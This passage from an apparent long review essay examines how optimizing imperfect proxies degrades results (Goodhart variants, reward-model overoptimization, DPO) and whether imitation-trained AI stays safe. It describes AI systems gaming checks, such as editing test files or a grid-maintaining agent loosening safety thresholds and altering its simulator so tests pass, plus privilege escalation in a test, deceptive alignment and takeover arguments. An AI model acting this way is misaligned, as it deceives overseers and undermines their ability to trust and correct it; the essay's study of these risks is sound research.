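It is getting harder to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this much less clear than its earlier judgments. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who are very different from the novices in the laboratory trial. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that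 take a lot of human work.

Anthropic, too, treats capability as only part of the risk. It rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than one it had already given that rating, and partly because its tests found no new worrying behaviour.

### Limits even for a perfectly aligned system

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took the capability view further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

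Altman and Brockman come closest to claiming that capability alone is enough to make an AI system dangerous. Whether it is depends on what counts as harm, since a perfectly aligned system would, by definition, do what people want. Altman and Brockman count the loss of human control as a harm in itself. A more practical worry is that nobody could confirm that a system was perfectly aligned if nobody could understand it. They propose requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models before going beyond the first threshold, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

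They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Such a limit would apply to a model that had never had any RL. But it could miss some dangerous progress, because RL can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that, on the same day, Anthropic said it would delay the text-prediction stage of its next model by at least six weeks to allow more time for work on security and alignment. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

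### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think this attention to capability is misplaced. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They believe people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual idea of superintelligence no longer holds once capability is distinguished from power. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence, and what an AI system can do likewise depends heavily on what people connect it to. A programming model that suggests changes for an engineer to review has much less power than an identical model that can install its own code on a bank's servers. Even a simple, faulty program could kill people if it controlled a chemical plant.

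This gives developers something to adjust besides training and capability. Narayanan and Kapoor list auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions it needs. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

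A capable enough system might take power that nobody gave it. In one assessment that OpenAI describes, Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine, which least privilege is supposed to prevent. This shows that limits on a system's permissions can depend on limits to its capability. Because Astra did this in a test of its abilities, the result doesn't show that it would do so against its instructions.

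Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them before anyone exploits them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient in this way than restrict who has the technology, because they think restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. OpenAI combined the two approaches in its plan for Astra. It first offered the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence.

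## How does optimizing an imperfect measure turn good results into bad ones?

Developers pick a proxy because, among the answers a model normally gives, the better ones tend to score higher. So choosing high-scoring answers should improve quality, though perhaps by less than expected from the scores. The pressure hypothesis therefore needs an explanation of why choosing them would ever make answers worse, and that explanation depends on the kind of errors in the proxy.

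### When the errors are mild

Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true value V plus an error X, both measured from their averages so that an average answer is at 0. Suppose also that V and X are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If an answer scores u, how good is it likely to be?

A score of u could come from any true value v, as long as the error is u − v. The probability of that combination is proportional to

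e^(−v² / 2var(V)) × e^(−(u − v)² / 2var(X))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. As v changes, this traces another bell curve, and the average of a bell curve is at its peak. The peak is where v / var(V) = (u − v) / var(X), which gives

expected true value = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

If values and errors are equally spread out, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then about 1.5 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above is about 3 points better. The proxy overstates how much better these answers are, but a higher score still means a better answer.

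This is regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this form as the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the fraction can discount the scores. Discounting every score by the same fraction makes expectations more realistic but doesn't change which answer ranks first.

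### Measuring the pressure

To see what happens as pressure rises, researchers need a way to measure it. Most use KL divergence, which compares how likely each answer is before and after optimization. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x), and the optimized one gives it with probability P(x), then

KL = the sum over all answers of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is in units called nats, and it is 0 if nothing has changed.

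For best-of-n, the calculation needs only ranks. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that score lower than a given one. A single answer is equally likely to have any q between 0 and 1, while the best of n has a probability density of n × q^(n−1). Putting these into the formula gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

if no two answers tie. The best of 16 answers is 1.84 nats from the starting model, the best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats away, and the best of 60,000 is 10 nats away. Each tenfold increase in the number of answers adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n is a slow way to apply pressure.

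This pressure is worth applying when errors are mild. If errors are as spread out as true values, the best-scoring of 16 answers has a true value that is, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by true value would do only somewhat better, at 1.77.

### When rare errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large, but other kinds of error can be. For example, a bug in a scoring program might give an answer a million points. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes extreme values rare but not negligible. Financial returns are one example.

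Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³. A true value above 10 then occurs about once in 10²³ answers, while an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000, so almost every answer that scores above 10 does so because of a large error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a measure's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting answers that score above a threshold stops helping as the threshold rises, because the expected true value of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, though the expected outcome is no worse than not optimizing at all.

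They also show that a KL penalty need not prevent this. With the same 1/x³ errors, a model could behave as before 99% of the time and otherwise pick an answer with an error above 1,000. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points. The starting model gives such an answer only once in a billion times, yet the new model's KL divergence from it would be only about 0.15 nats. If the model instead picked an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, its average score would still rise by at least 10 points, and the divergence would drop to about 0.0003 nats. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the first change would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

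The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

The effect of optimization depends less on the size of typical errors than on whether the error or the true objective has the heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimization stays useful when the true objective has the heavier tail, because the highest scores then mostly belong to real successes. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if errors follow a power law with a heavier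 tail than the true objective's, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of texts with two of them. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would score extremely highly. A model that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, while its KL divergence from the original model would be 13 nats. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

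### When the errors favour bad answers

Errors that are independent of an answer's quality can waste all the effort put into optimization, but they can't make the selected answers worse on average than answers chosen at random. This is because a better answer needs less luck to reach any given score. Good results turn bad only if the errors favour worse answers, as when an AI system gets credit from automatic tests by editing the test file.

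*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to explain how a reward model can pick up such errors. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the reward model may learn to reward length. A language model can then score higher by padding its answers without adding information. This is causal Goodhart, because length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it.

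Alternatively, longer answers might really be better, but only up to the lengths the reward model was trained on. Past that point, extra length makes an answer worse while the score keeps rising. This is extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range where the proxy worked. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply. The remaining mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which the model manipulates the proxy.

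Choosing the highest-scoring answers can fail to find good ones even when errors average zero at every level of quality, if the errors are larger for some answers than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normally distributed and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors. Very high scores almost always belong to these middling answers, because large errors are far more common than outstanding quality. However high the score, the expected true value is never more than one standard deviation above average.

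### The rise and the fall

Measuring this with human raters would be expensive, since someone would have to judge new answers at every level of pressure. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

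The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL, these curves fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

RL: gain in gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how much overoptimization lowers it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. They worked out the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

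For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain is d − 0.2d², which peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. That is a KL of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain falls back to zero when d is 5, at 25 nats, and further optimization leaves the model worse than when it started. Reaching 25 nats by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody would do it by accident in this example.

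RL can go much further than best-of-n because each step builds on the last, and its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. It used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL can't be used to compare the pressure different methods apply, since a model can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward. The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak in gold reward.

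The experiments also offer a small test of the capability hypothesis. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit a flawed reward model sooner. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable enough for adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that are.

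Adding a KL penalty to RL made training settle at a smaller KL, but at any given KL the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty worked like stopping early, which is useful only if you know where the gold reward peaks. This result may depend on the training settings.

The fall in the 2022 experiments is puzzling because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce a fall. They suspect that the errors in the 2022 experiments weren't independent, and that whatever earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse. Or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

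### Overoptimization without a reward model

Developers can also train on people's preferences without a separate reward model or RL. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other, and adjusts the language model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If overoptimization came from RL or from a faulty reward model, DPO should avoid it.

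Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that too much optimization can also make results worse when models are trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 judge how often the summaries beat ones written by people. As they let the models move further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, this win rate rose and then fell. When the limits on KL divergence were loose, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for RL also fitted these results, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well.

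Rafailov and colleagues argue that results get worse because the training objective leaves too much undetermined. The objective depends on how much more likely the preferred answer becomes relative to the rejected one, so the model can satisfy it while also raising the probability of answers that nobody compared, some of which may be bad.

In these experiments, smaller models overoptimized more, which is the opposite of what the simple capability hypothesis predicts. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from its starting point under the same settings and began to overoptimize almost at once. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO. Weaker models also relied more on length, a feature that is easy to learn, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

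Overoptimization can therefore happen without RL. These methods still push a model towards what people preferred and away from what they rejected, so the result doesn't show that plain imitation has the same problem. GPT-4's judgement is also a proxy for good summaries, so some of the rise and fall may reflect its biases.

### How much pressure the data can support

More evidence about what people want should let developers optimize harder before the proxy fails. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much. Their model has a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. If raters supply M comparisons and the developer allows a KL of K nats, then

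gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where min means the smaller of the two quantities. The K part applies even to someone who knows every true value. The best of n independent normal values is on average about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, and choosing it costs roughly ln n nats. The other part comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so nobody can expect to do better than the best of those 2pM.

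Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons supports at most about 0.7 nats of extra pressure. When data is the limit, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies the possible gain in the formula by only about 1.4.

Once K exceeds the part that depends on data, the limit stops rising, which by itself implies a plateau. A proxy that gave every untested answer an average score would stay on the plateau, because extra pressure would have no further effect. But a trained reward model estimates the value of untested answers from the ones it was trained on, and some of its estimates are much too high. Extra pressure moves the language model towards those mistakes, and the gold reward falls. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it allows for this fall but doesn't predict when it begins or how steep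 it is.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data M, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the square root. The square root fit significantly better with larger proxies and noise-free labels. The tests used no human ratings and approximated RL by reweighting sampled answers rather than training a model.

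### Pressure through weights, selection and prompts

Selection alone can bring out a trick that training never rewarded. If someone runs the imitating copy in the programming example 1,000 times and keeps the attempt that passes the most tests, that attempt may well have passed them by editing the test file.

Rewriting a prompt can have the same effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own instructions to score better with an AI judge. One revision raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

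Wahi compares changing a model's weights (its parameters), selecting outputs and revising prompts, using a made-up model with five possible answers and two flawed proxies:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

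The average true value starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare answers, so moderate selection helps but stronger selection hurts. Choosing the highest-scoring of 8 answers raises the average to 0.68, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.29, and it approaches 0.10 as the number of answers grows further. Proxy B overrates the most common answer, so selection does harm immediately. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers lowers the average to 0.18, even though it changes the distribution of answers by less than 0.2 nats.

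A simple stand-in for prompt revision could shift the model only in one direction or its opposite, and only by a limited amount. It kept an average of 0.60 under Proxy A but fell to 0.04 under Proxy B. None of the three methods is safest for every flaw, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety if the flaw lies close to what the model already does. Wahi ran no new experiments on language models, so the paper argues that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

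Limiting KL gives some protection when the proxy's errors stay within a fixed range. If that range has width w, optimization can widen the average gap between proxy and true value by at most w√(KL/2). With w = 1, a KL of 0.02 nats allows at most 0.1 of extra error. At 6.25 nats, the bound is 1.77, which is wider than the whole range and so rules out nothing. A heavily trained language model can easily reach a KL that high.

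### From a lower score to a catastrophe

At 25 nats, the answers from the model in the best-of-n example are only as good as they were at the start. Beyond that, they are worse than an untrained copy's, and a developer who noticed could discard the model. The curves measure how far the true reward falls, but not how much harm results, since a bad summary and an act that kills people could both count as low true reward.

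In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note, as Byrnes does, that exploits of flawed objectives have mostly been harmless and fixable so far. They then ask what a catastrophe requires beyond a flawed objective. They define a catastrophe as a result below a chosen threshold between two reference results. The better one is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about its environment or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The worse one comes from a very capable agent that pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, and might rearrange the world to achieve it.

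One illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The measured number of outages falls, while the risk of a disastrous blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted.

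Developers could forbid this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many others to list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective needs an enormous amount of information about what people want. The amount depends on the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the objective must identify before one is achievable. They suggest that the coding agent's objective could need millions or billions of terabytes.

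That result depends heavily on the assumption that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are more predictable, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large if similar outcomes are also about equally achievable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to later work. The proof also concerns an agent that finds the best possible plan for a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Such an agent is a far stronger optimizer than any in the experiments on reward models.

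Marklund and colleagues also prove that, with the right amount of restraint, an agent can do better than the baseline even when its objective contains very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable objective and level of restraint exist, but it doesn't give developers a way to find them. They describe the restraint as a limit on capability, but in their formula it changes only how strictly the agent maximizes the proxy, not how much the agent knows about its environment. That makes it a limit on optimization pressure, in the sense Karwowski and colleagues use for their simulated worlds. The agent still needs knowledge of its environment to find the catastrophic plan, so the argument fits the joint hypothesis best.

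## Is a system trained to imitate people safe however capable it becomes?

A system trained only to imitate people should stay fairly safe as it becomes more capable if the pressure hypothesis is right, but should become dangerous anyway if the capability hypothesis is right. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that such a system would stay safe, at least in terms of the risk of human extinction.

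They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let everyone die. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes it to imitate people better. As an imitator improves at its task, it behaves more like a human, whereas an agent with a flawed reward may improve by finding more harmful ways to exploit that reward.

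The claim is narrower than the title may suggest. An imitator could still write the attack on the hospital if someone asked. People also commit fraud and start wars, so even without killing everyone, a faithful imitator of the wrong people could do a lot of harm.

Lack of ability may also explain why nobody has taken over the world. Nobody can make a million copies of themselves, so there is no record of what a person would do with that power, and an imitator that had it would have to extrapolate. The point about extinction holds up better, since most people would presumably not want humanity to die out however powerful they became, though some might well want to rule.

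### How strongly training discourages a rare mistake

Training pushes hard against common mistakes and very weakly against rare ones. Suppose people never take a certain catastrophic action, but the imitator gives it a probability of ε. The probabilities of everything else then shrink by a factor of 1 − ε, so the imitator's average prediction error, measured in nats, rises by

−ln(1 − ε) ≈ ε

If ε is 10%, it adds about 0.1 nats to the loss, and training would soon correct the error. If ε is one in a million, it adds about a millionth of a nat, which could easily go unnoticed. Yet a system that faced this choice a billion times would take the action about 1,000 times.

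Taking over the world would take a long series of such actions. If they were independent, even two in a row would happen only once in a trillion attempts. But they may not be independent, because after one strange action the imitator is in a situation no person has been in, and it has little evidence about what to do next.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this problem with an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help. They prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rare. A deployed language model usually has no demonstrator to ask, so the proof doesn't cover it.

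### Six arguments against imitation

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator takes control of its behaviour.

Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and whatever part makes those decisions might seize the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected a computation inside the predictor. It can explain everything its choices have done so far without supposing that they affect the outside world, so it would have no reason to seize resources.

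In Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument, a predictor might assign some probability to the hypothesis that its data comes from intelligent beings elsewhere, who reproduce human behaviour accurately and then insert a well-timed mistake that serves their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data has a simpler explanation without these beings. Christiano himself thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

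In the Character Destiny Argument, based on a story by Gwern Branwen, an imitator treats its own recent output as the beginning of a tale about an AI takeover and continues it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author could describe a takeover but couldn't write a plan that would work, so an accurate imitation of the author wouldn't contain one either. This reply assumes that the imitator's plans are no better than a human author's.

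The other three are the Simplicity of Optimality Argument, the Rational Subroutine Argument and the Deceptive Alignment Argument.

### Could an imitator learn to plan too well?

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people's decisions come partly from planning, a flexible network trained to reproduce those decisions should learn something like planning. In the discussion of the post, he explains that a preference for simple solutions favours a planning process over a long list of situations and responses. But the network probably won't learn exactly the process people use. For example, a person might plan a limited number of steps ahead, and the network might learn to plan without that limit.

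Cohen and Hutter restate this as a claim about simplicity. "Achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might explain some of its data by the simpler idea and later pursue X as effectively as possible. For almost any X, that could involve taking control of everything that might interfere.

They reply that no one has ever behaved optimally in that sense. Someone who agonizes over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but doesn't seize the world's computers to check the grammar. An imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to notice the difference between trying hard and acting optimally. If a few of the recorded actions happened to be optimal, the imitator would need a clumsy rule that people usually act like people but act like perfect planners in special cases.

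How well this works depends on how far the learned planner departs from the human one. If it would choose differently in one of every 10,000 recorded decisions, a million records would contain about 100 disagreements, which is plenty for training to correct it. A perfect planner would disagree with people far more often, because it would see chances to gather resources almost everywhere. But a planner that is only somewhat too ambitious might differ from people only in situations that the records don't contain. The records then can't determine whether the network learns that planner or the human one, just as the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze couldn't determine what the agent was looking for.

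The reply is therefore strong against the planner in Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, but weaker against the one Krueger describes. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He said that an imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and that developers might restrict the network to keep it from learning to plan.

### Does imitating a planner create a dangerous one?

Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument starts from the observation that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. In Cohen and Hutter's account of this view, which they oppose, the part of the system with this ability would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would then control them.

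The first objection is that people's reasoning is a bit lazy, so a system that imitates them needs to reproduce lazy reasoning. Nobody has shown that reasoning without limits would help it predict anything.

Their second objection is that a planning subroutine doesn't carry out its plans. It takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions achieve, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and operate a bank account. The subroutine can work out which keys to press, but no computers get made until something sends the emails. Inside an imitator, the plan is just an intermediate result that helps predict what a person would do next.

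This is a good answer to the idea that the subroutine would break out by itself. It is less reassuring once people connect the imitator to an email account, because the system can then carry out the imitated person's plan. The danger depends on whom the system is imitating and what it can access. A language model learns from the writing of many people, some of them malicious, and a prompt can lead it to imitate any of them. The same ability to plan could serve either a decent programmer's aims or a thief's, depending on the conversation.

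### Could a hidden agent survive training?

Hubinger and colleagues also described deceptive alignment. A network might learn a goal of its own, understand that it is in training, and behave well so that training doesn't change the goal. Once deployed, it would stop behaving well and pursue its own goal.

Cohen and Hutter adapt this to imitation. One possible network outputs a simulation of what a person would do. Another contains an agent that has its own goal and can simulate people. During training, this agent outputs the simulation too, so both networks match the data equally well. They differ only after training, when the second might try to take control.

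According to the first reply, the hidden agent would have to believe that it will continue to exist after the next adjustment to the network's parameters, and that it will one day affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter see little reason for it to form these beliefs, because they don't help it predict human behaviour. It only needs to understand the computation it is part of, which ends as soon as the network has made its prediction.

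This reply seems weaker for language models, because their training text can describe how companies train and release such models. Cohen and Hutter would say that applying these facts to one's own choices is an extra step beyond knowing them, and that it brings no benefit during training. That is true, but the step is much smaller for a system that already knows the facts.

The second reply is better. During training, the hidden agent's only useful job is to approve the output of the part that simulates people. "A rock could do that," Cohen and Hutter write. A fixed "yes" would work just as well, and the agent's parameters could do something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent even if it behaves perfectly.

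The case is harder if the same parameters both run the simulation and pursue the hidden goal. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to recognize both images and sounds. If its trainers stop giving it sounds, its ability to recognize them fades as its parameters specialize in images. They expect a hidden goal to fade the same way, but they admit that this depends on the network's design and is "not a knockdown argument". They don't estimate how long it would take.

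The second reply also suggests a difference between imitation and RL. In RL, an agent inside the network that plans towards outcomes can raise the network's reward by doing so. In imitation, such an agent helps only if it improves the match with human behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues drew their examples from RL, and Cohen and Hutter complain that people have applied the conclusion to imitation without a separate argument.

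### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Cohen and Hutter reason from how a good imitator behaves, while Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, focuses more on the abilities it would need. He argues that the task used to train GPTs, the family of text-predicting models behind ChatGPT, can require more than human intelligence.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone can write the line "3233, 53, 61" by choosing 53 and 61 and multiplying them. But a model that reads from left to right gets 3233 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. This is easy for small numbers, but no known method could do it in a reasonable time for very large ones, even though anybody with a computer can write the line.

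Much ordinary text has this property to some degree. A scientist writes the results section after doing the experiment, while the model is supposed to predict the results beforehand. A person may spend an hour writing rap battle lyrics that the model has to predict as it goes along. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who correctly guesses the errors of the person she plays without being equally prone to error herself.

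Yudkowsky concludes that predicting the internet's text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved such a different problem by thinking as people do. One reader objected that he had proved only that the training task keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. That doesn't show that any real model will reach such a level, or how it would think if it did. Another commenter defended the comparison with being a human by reading it as "as good as a human is at that task", and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading.

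On that reading, he is right about what training rewards, but rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it. For example, training also rewards the model for factoring enormous numbers, and the model doesn't learn to do it.

Yudkowsky could be right, and so could Cohen and Hutter. A perfect predictor might write exactly what people write while having abilities that none of them have, but some of those abilities could also appear in its output. If a model could predict results sections accurately, anyone could learn the outcome of a new experiment by giving the model a description of it. The text would look like a human scientist's work, but no human could have written it without doing the experiment. This undermines the reply to the Character Destiny Argument, because that reply assumed that an imitator plans no better than the people it imitates.

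### How far imitators have surpassed their sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed in a small chess experiment that a system can outplay everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online games. They used only games by players below a certain rating, which is an estimate of a player's strength based on past results. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules.

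The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a very low temperature, which makes a model strongly favour its most likely moves. At the normal temperature, the model chooses each move as often as the players did, so its expected result is an average of theirs and can't beat the best player's.

Suppose players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different blunders, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but an imitator that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Low temperature works like a vote among the players, which cancels out their separate mistakes. Low temperature wouldn't help if 60% of the players made the same blunder.

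Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because stronger players choose more similar moves, so fewer of their mistakes cancel out in the vote. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model could find new solutions a human expert couldn't.

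Later work identified more ways for a model to outperform the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. In one test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts would agree on each correct answer, while the wrong answers were scattered, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

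A model can also benefit from specialists, provided they write mostly about what they know. Cryptographers write more about codes and lawyers more about contracts, so the model can learn each subject mainly from the better source. Finally, it can combine facts from different sources. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, a model trained on the writing of both may be able to name the birthplace of the company's founder, which neither expert could do.

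In all these cases, the models correct or combine what their sources already knew. The results are consistent with Byrnes's prediction that imitation alone won't keep inventing new fields, but they show that an imitator can surpass the best individual it learned from. An imitator with the combined knowledge of many professions and few of their careless mistakes could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, even if it never discovered anything. It could become this capable without being rewarded for outcomes.

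### When the demonstrator is another AI

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers systems trained only to imitate people, but most language models also go through RL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) found that a KL penalty for diverging from the original imitator does not reliably control an advanced RL agent, even when the imitator learned from someone trustworthy.

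Imitation can also carry over the effects of RL. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-trained teachers as widely used to train smaller models and to give later rounds of RL a better start. Some students learn from answers their teacher produced during RL. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses almost 240,000 such answers from RL on math problems, first for imitation and then for DPO.

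Suppose the company in the programming example makes a third copy of its model and trains it to imitate the score-trained copy. The third copy never receives a reward for passing a test. But if the score-trained copy edits the test file in 5% of its attempts, a good imitation will do so in about 5% as well. The argument that a bad act would be a bad imitation fails here, because the third copy would be a worse imitation if it stopped cheating.

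Filtering out the attempts with edited tests would remove the visible problem, but experiments on distillation suggest it may not remove everything. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model to be more or less willing to accept harm to people in the course of a job. In a test of such decisions, the harm-accepting teacher avoided the harmful option 25% of the time, and the harm-avoiding teacher 56%. Both teachers then answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both got right. None of the material involved harmful requests or refusals.

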